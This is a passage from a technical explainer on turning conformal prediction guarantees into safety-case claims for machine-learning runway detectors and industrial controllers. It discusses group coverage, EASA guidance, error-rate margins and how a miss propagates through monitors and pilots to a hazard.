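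A single threshold gave coverage that varied substantially between these subgroups. Thresholds that changed with the ten directions kept coverage near 90% in every subgroup. The version fitted once had slightly too little coverage overall and the method of Gibbs and colleagues had slightly too much, but the first was about 8,000 times faster. That difference could decide which method is practical for a camera that produces 30 images per second.

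This is encouraging evidence that calibration by group works on images, but the conditions were easy. Each subgroup contained a fifth of the test images, whereas night fog made up only a fiftieth in the earlier example. The thresholds also used the same ten directions that defined the subgroups, so the experiment did not test coverage in groups the developer had not anticipated.

### Whether hazard analysis names the right groups

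A safety engineer might reply that nobody needs coverage for every conceivable group. *Hazard analysis*, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, already produces a list of dangerous conditions. For a railway camera, these might include night fog, low sun, heavy snow and a dirty lens. The developer could calibrate for each condition and ignore the strange groups that make the general problem impossible.

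This is a good reply for conditions on the list. The impossibility result does not apply to a modest number of named groups, and separate calibration and the method of Gibbs and colleagues each provide the coverage the assessor wants. The developer must collect enough data in each condition, which may be expensive but is ordinary engineering work.

The system must also recognise the condition in service. In the earlier example, where errors reach 1 m in clear weather and 4 m in fog, separate 95% margins would be 0.95 m and 3.8 m. If a fog detector overlooks a fifth of the foggy images, those images get the clear-weather margin, which covers only 24% of their errors. Coverage in fog falls to

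0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 24% ≈ 81%.

The developer could define the group as "images that the detector classifies as foggy" and calibrate on those. The guarantee would then hold for that group, but coverage in real fog would still be about 81%. A separate visibility sensor might recognise fog more reliably. Otherwise, the developer can use the 3.8 m margin for every image. Foggy images would then get the margin they need even if the system doesn't recognise them, but the intervals would be four times as wide in clear weather.

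Guaranteeing coverage for each listed group does not ensure coverage under conditions that nobody listed. Suppose sunlight reflected from wet overhead cables hides the signal in one image in 1,000, and the prediction set omits the correct answer every time. Overall coverage could still be 95%, or even 99.9%. Coverage could also be 95% in every listed group, as long as the affected images are a small part of each. If the reflections never occurred during calibration, the guarantee does not limit the miss rate for these images.

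Developers can look for unlisted conditions by examining the misses in held-out data, but rare conditions are hard to find this way. At a 5% miss rate, 1,000 held-out images would produce about 50 misses, of which on average only one would come from reflections off wet cables. An engineer would have little reason to single it out. With 100,000 images, about 100 of the 5,000 misses would come from reflections, enough to reveal a pattern if someone thought to compare images by the state of the cables. Searching for many possible patterns will also turn up some by chance, so the developer would need fresh images to confirm the problem and more images of wet cables to calibrate for it.

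## What a safety case could claim from a conformal guarantee

After calibrating a detector for every condition on the hazard list, a developer still has to turn the result into an argument that a regulator will accept. A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as "this landing aid is acceptably safe", and breaks it into narrower claims until each rests on evidence that an assessor can check. A conformal guarantee can support the narrower claim about how often the prediction sets miss the true value.

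### What European aviation guidance asks for

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers systems that assist a human or work alongside one. For many objectives, EASA lists "anticipated means of compliance", the kinds of evidence it expects to accept. Those for safety assessment do not mention conformal prediction, so an applicant using the method would have to show which of EASA's requests it meets.

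A conformal guarantee most closely matches EASA's request for a conservative estimate of how often the component will fail, which applies whenever the safety requirements are numerical. EASA warns that error rates estimated for unseen data are averages and that applicants should allow for this. Marginal coverage is also an average, so the stricter threshold described earlier (the 961st smallest of 999 scores for a 5% miss rate) is much closer to what EASA asks for than the usual 950th.

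EASA also asks applicants to list every source of uncertainty and classify it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as conditions missing from the training data, and *aleatory* uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise. A wide prediction interval could result from either, so the applicant would have to classify the sources separately.

EASA expects a monitor and a safe response for inputs outside the operational design domain, and acknowledges that monitoring is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings. After approval, the applicant must record service data and use thresholds set in advance to check that the design assumptions still hold. A conformal test martingale could be one of these checks if true labels become available.

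EASA will not initially accept machine-learning components that require either of the two highest development assurance levels, which demand the most rigorous development because a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It would therefore reject a detector whose errors could directly cause a crash, however high its coverage.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA's terms of reference for this rulemaking are based on the 2024 guidance, so the requests in that guidance will probably shape the eventual rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the separate branches of aviation.

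### A safety process based on test errors

*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis from Turin written with Leonardo's helicopter division, turns EASA's requests into numerical requirements for models that predict a quantity. It starts with the largest tolerable error and measures the *exceedance rate*, the share of test examples whose error is larger than that. It does not use conformal prediction.

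If the worst failure would be "major", for instance a significant increase in the crew's workload, the exceedance rate must be at most 5% − ε. The margin ε allows for a lucky test sample. Dalla Corte suggests calculating it from Hoeffding's inequality, so that the measured and true rates differ by more than ε with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000:

2 × exp(−2nε²) = 0.0001.

With n = 10,000 independent test examples, ε is about 2.2 percentage points, and the model passes if it exceeds the tolerance at most 277 times. An exact binomial calculation with the same risk would allow about 420. With 1,980 examples or fewer, ε is larger than 5%, so even a model that never exceeded the tolerance would fail.

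Dalla Corte adds a 7.5% limit on the exceedance rate in the conditions where the model does worst, but includes no margin for chance. In his illustration, the hardest condition is night with visibility under 1 km, which has only 96 validation examples. If the test set also had 96 examples of that condition, a model with seven exceedances would pass, although its true rate there could be about 13%.

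This process measures how often the model's error exceeds a fixed tolerance, while conformal prediction calculates the margin needed for a chosen miss rate. If a model is not accurate enough, Dalla Corte would have the developer retrain it or exclude the difficult conditions. A conformal method would return a larger margin, which helps only if the rest of the system can use it. His example is a hypothetical aid that predicts a helicopter's position ten seconds ahead, with a tolerance of 0.2 nautical miles (about 370 m) derived from a navigation standard. A valid conformal margin of 500 m would not meet this requirement.

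Dalla Corte also sketches how to convert an error rate per prediction into a failure rate per flight hour. The helicopter aid makes five predictions per second, or 18,000 per hour. If a failure requires seven exceedances in a row, each with a probability of 5%, his formula gives

(18,000 / 7) × 0.05⁷ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

The formula underestimates the rate because it divides the hour into separate blocks of seven predictions and misses runs that cross from one block into the next. Including them raises the result to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which pushes it just over the limit of 10⁻⁵ that European rules for large helicopters set for hardware failures with major effects.

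The formula also treats errors as independent, which is a more serious problem. The network bases each prediction on the last 60 readings, and consecutive predictions share 59 of them, so errors would tend to come in long runs. Dalla Corte recognises that independence is a strong assumption, so he left the conversion out of his main process.

### A go or no-go decision for learned controllers

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal calibration to decide whether an industrial controller should go into service. The controllers learn by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning). Jang and colleagues tested the scheme on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant.

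1. Simulate each controller under stresses such as sensor noise and delays, and have a neural network use the results to predict its risk, r, between 0 and 1.
2. Run 500 calibration controllers through fresh scenarios. Label a controller unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of them.
3. Give each safe calibration controller a score of 0 and each unsafe one a score of 1 − r. With α = 0.1, the threshold q is the 451st smallest score.
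4. Deploy a new controller if r + q is at most 0.05, and reject it if r is above 0.05. Otherwise abstain and let a conventional controller run the plant.

An unsafe controller can pass only if r is at most 0.05 − q, which makes its score at least 0.95 + q. If the new controller is exchangeable with the calibration controllers, its score exceeds q with probability at most 10%. The probability that it is both unsafe and deployed is therefore also at most 10%.

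This guarantee is weaker than an operator might assume. If 8% of all controllers were unsafe, deploying all of them would satisfy it. If the scheme deployed one controller in five, half of those deployed could be unsafe without violating it. In the simulations, 4.4% of the deployed controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative, so the scheme performed much better than its guarantee requires.

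Exchangeability is harder to justify for controllers than for images. The calibration controllers came from 18 training configurations, each run with 28 random seeds. Controllers trained with the same configuration may fail in similar ways, so 500 from this pool could provide much less information than 500 independent designs. Jang and colleagues call the pool a "practical approximation" to an exchangeable one.

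A real applicant would also choose which controller to submit. Suppose that 4% of trained controllers are unsafe but the neural network predicts that they are safe. A developer who trains 20 independently has a 1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56% chance of producing at least one such controller. If the developer then submits the controller with the lowest predicted risk, it may well be an unsafe one. Jang and colleagues say this kind of selection violates their assumption.

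When operating conditions differed by 30% from those specified in advance, the share of deployed controllers that were unsafe rose to 19.4%, or 9.2% with continual recalibration. Jang and colleagues say that the scheme should not replace certification in fields such as aviation.

A certifier assessing a runway detector does not have to assume that controllers are exchangeable. The applicant submits one trained network, and the calibration examples are approaches flown with that network, so only the approaches have to be exchangeable.

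### A sample claim for a runway detector

A claim specific enough to assess might read:

> On daytime approaches to the 40 listed runways, with visibility above 5 km and the stated mix of weather and sun angles, detector version 3.2 with camera model A will leave part of the runway outside its enlarged box for ten or more frames in a row on at most 5% of approaches. We have 95% confidence in this limit, based on 999 independent approaches recorded in normal service.

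As in the earlier landing example, the unit is an approach, and a miss counts only if it lasts ten frames. The published runway study instead counted single images and allowed a 30% miss rate.

To calculate the margin, the developer measures how far each box would have to grow to contain the whole runway. A frame with no box counts as an infinite error. For every run of ten frames, the developer takes the smallest of the ten errors, since any smaller margin would fail in all ten frames. The largest of these values is the approach's score, and the 961st smallest of the 999 scores is the margin. If 39 or more approaches contain ten consecutive frames with no box, the margin is infinite and the developer cannot make the claim. Undetected runways therefore count against the detector, unlike in the published study.

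The claim specifies a mix of conditions because average coverage depends on how often each condition occurs, which a list of permitted conditions does not specify. Dalla Corte, following EASA, defines an operational design domain by both the range and the distribution of its operating parameters, so an applicant could include this mix in the domain's definition.

The theorem connects the calibration data to the claim only if several premises are true. The safety case should give separate evidence for each premise and state in advance what would defeat it.

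| Premise | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The calibration approaches are independent and represent service | A sampling plan covering dates, runways, crews and weather | Half of the approaches come from one week at one airport |
| Nobody used these approaches for training or design choices | Dated records of the data split and of every use of the data | The developer chose between two networks by their scores on these approaches |
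| The true runway positions are accurate | Surveyed runway corners and a second measurement of a sample | Position errors are as large as the margin |
| The calibrated system is the one in service | A rerun on the aircraft's own computer | A compressed version of the network produces different boxes |
| The landing system tolerates nine bad frames in a row | Tests with deliberately wrong boxes | Guidance becomes unsafe after five |
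| No important condition has a much higher miss rate | Separate calibration for each condition in the hazard analysis | The box fails on 40% of approaches into low sun |
| Service conditions stay the same | Labelled approaches collected after approval, with a preset alarm | New runway markings double the miss rate |

Only the second premise is entirely under the developer's control. The fourth may be easy to overlook, but it can fail when a network is moved to its operational hardware. Dalla Corte notes that this move usually involves changes such as pruning, which removes connections, and quantisation, which stores numbers with less precision. Calibrating after these changes avoids the problem.

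### From a miss to a hazard

A miss is dangerous only if the other safeguards fail as well. Suppose that a monitor overlooks 10% of misses, and that the pilot, who is the backup, fails to notice 1% of those. The probability of a hazard is then

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per approach,

or one in 20,000. If every flight lasts an hour and includes one approach, this is five times the 10⁻⁵ per flight hour that the helicopter rules allow for major hardware failures. Dalla Corte doubts that hardware limits suit machine learning, but the comparison shows how much a system with a 5% miss rate relies on its other safeguards.

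Conformal prediction supplies only the first factor. The other two are the probability that the monitor fails when the detector has missed, and the probability that the pilot fails when both the detector and the monitor have failed. Estimates of these from ordinary flights could be far too optimistic, because the same conditions may cause all three to fail.

Low sun is a plausible example. Suppose it accounts for 2 of the 5 percentage points of misses. It also blinds the monitor, which overlooks 60% of these misses, and the pilot, who fails to notice 20% of what remains. The total becomes

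0.02 × 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.03 × 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻³,

almost 50 times the original estimate, although the detector's miss rate is still 5%. EASA asks applicants to check for this when they rely on redundant components, for example by showing that the components' errors are uncorrelated.

Measuring the conditional factors in ordinary service takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor overlooks at most 10% of misses, the developer needs 29 misses with none overlooked, which takes about 580 approaches. Showing the pilot's 1% with the same confidence requires 299 cases in which both the detector and the monitor have failed. These occur on one approach in 200, so the developer needs about 60,000 approaches.

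Testing the whole system directly would also take about 60,000 approaches without a single hazard. Splitting the calculation into factors therefore saves data only if the developer can produce misses deliberately, for instance by showing pilots wrong guidance in a simulator. An assessor would then have to judge whether the artificial misses resemble the real ones. If each of the three factors has its own 95% bound, the guaranteed confidence in their product is only 85%.

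The product also covers only one way a hazard can arise. When the monitor catches a miss, the aircraft breaks off the landing, which would happen on 4.5% of approaches even without false alarms. If one in 10,000 of these manoeuvres goes wrong, they add 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of a hazard per approach. The network that finds the runway's corners can also make a mistake inside a correct box, and no guarantee about boxes limits how often that happens.

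### Calibration and a separate test

An ordinary test on 999 independent approaches supports the same 5% limit if the detector fails on at most 38 of them, so the choice between an ordinary test and conformal calibration depends on whether the margin is already set. If a regulation fixes the tolerance, as in the helicopter example, counting the errors that exceed it is enough. If the next component can work with boxes of various sizes, calibration finds the size needed for the chosen miss rate.

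A safety case may need both the conformal guarantee and a test of the finished system, because developers usually change the system after calibrating it. They add a monitor, adjust the tracker or rewrite the code for the aircraft's computer. The theorem does not cover those changes, so the complete, frozen system has to be tested on fresh approaches. The test can also reveal mistakes in the calibration itself, such as leaked training data or a missing "+1". If the test approaches come from the same flights as the calibration approaches, they will share any bias in how those flights were selected, so approaches from a later season would make a better test.

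A developer who expects a separate test should calibrate more cautiously. Suppose the test also uses 999 approaches and allows 38 failures. A margin set at the 950th smallest calibration score, the usual choice for 5%, has only about a 12% chance of passing. With the 961st score, the chance is exactly one half, because either sample is equally likely to have the larger 39th-highest score. Using the 975th score raises the chance to about 96% and lowers the average miss rate to 2.5%, but it makes the boxes larger. Calibration and testing together would require almost 2,000 approaches.

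### Retraining and new cameras

Retraining changes the network's errors, so the guarantee no longer covers the old margin. The developer may be able to run the new network on the 999 stored recordings and calculate a new margin within hours. The new margin is valid only if those recordings did not influence the retraining. If engineers studied the worst calibration approaches and then collected similar training images, the calibration set has influenced the network, and the calibration scores may be too low.

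Choosing between several versions on the same recordings creates a similar problem, but the developer can correct for it. Suppose the developer trains ten versions without using the calibration set and wants to keep the one with the smallest margin. The developer can keep the total chance of an unrepresentative calibration set at 5% by allowing each version a 0.5% chance instead of 5%. Each version's margin is then the 967th smallest score instead of the 961st.

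The developer will also need new flights if the new network's boxes change how pilots fly the approach.

A new camera changes the images, so the old recordings are no longer exchangeable with those in service, even if the network is unchanged. The developer has to fly another 999 approaches to make the same claim. At two landings a day, that takes one aircraft about 16 months, or a fleet of 20 about 25 days. Until then, the certified claim applies only to aircraft with the old camera.
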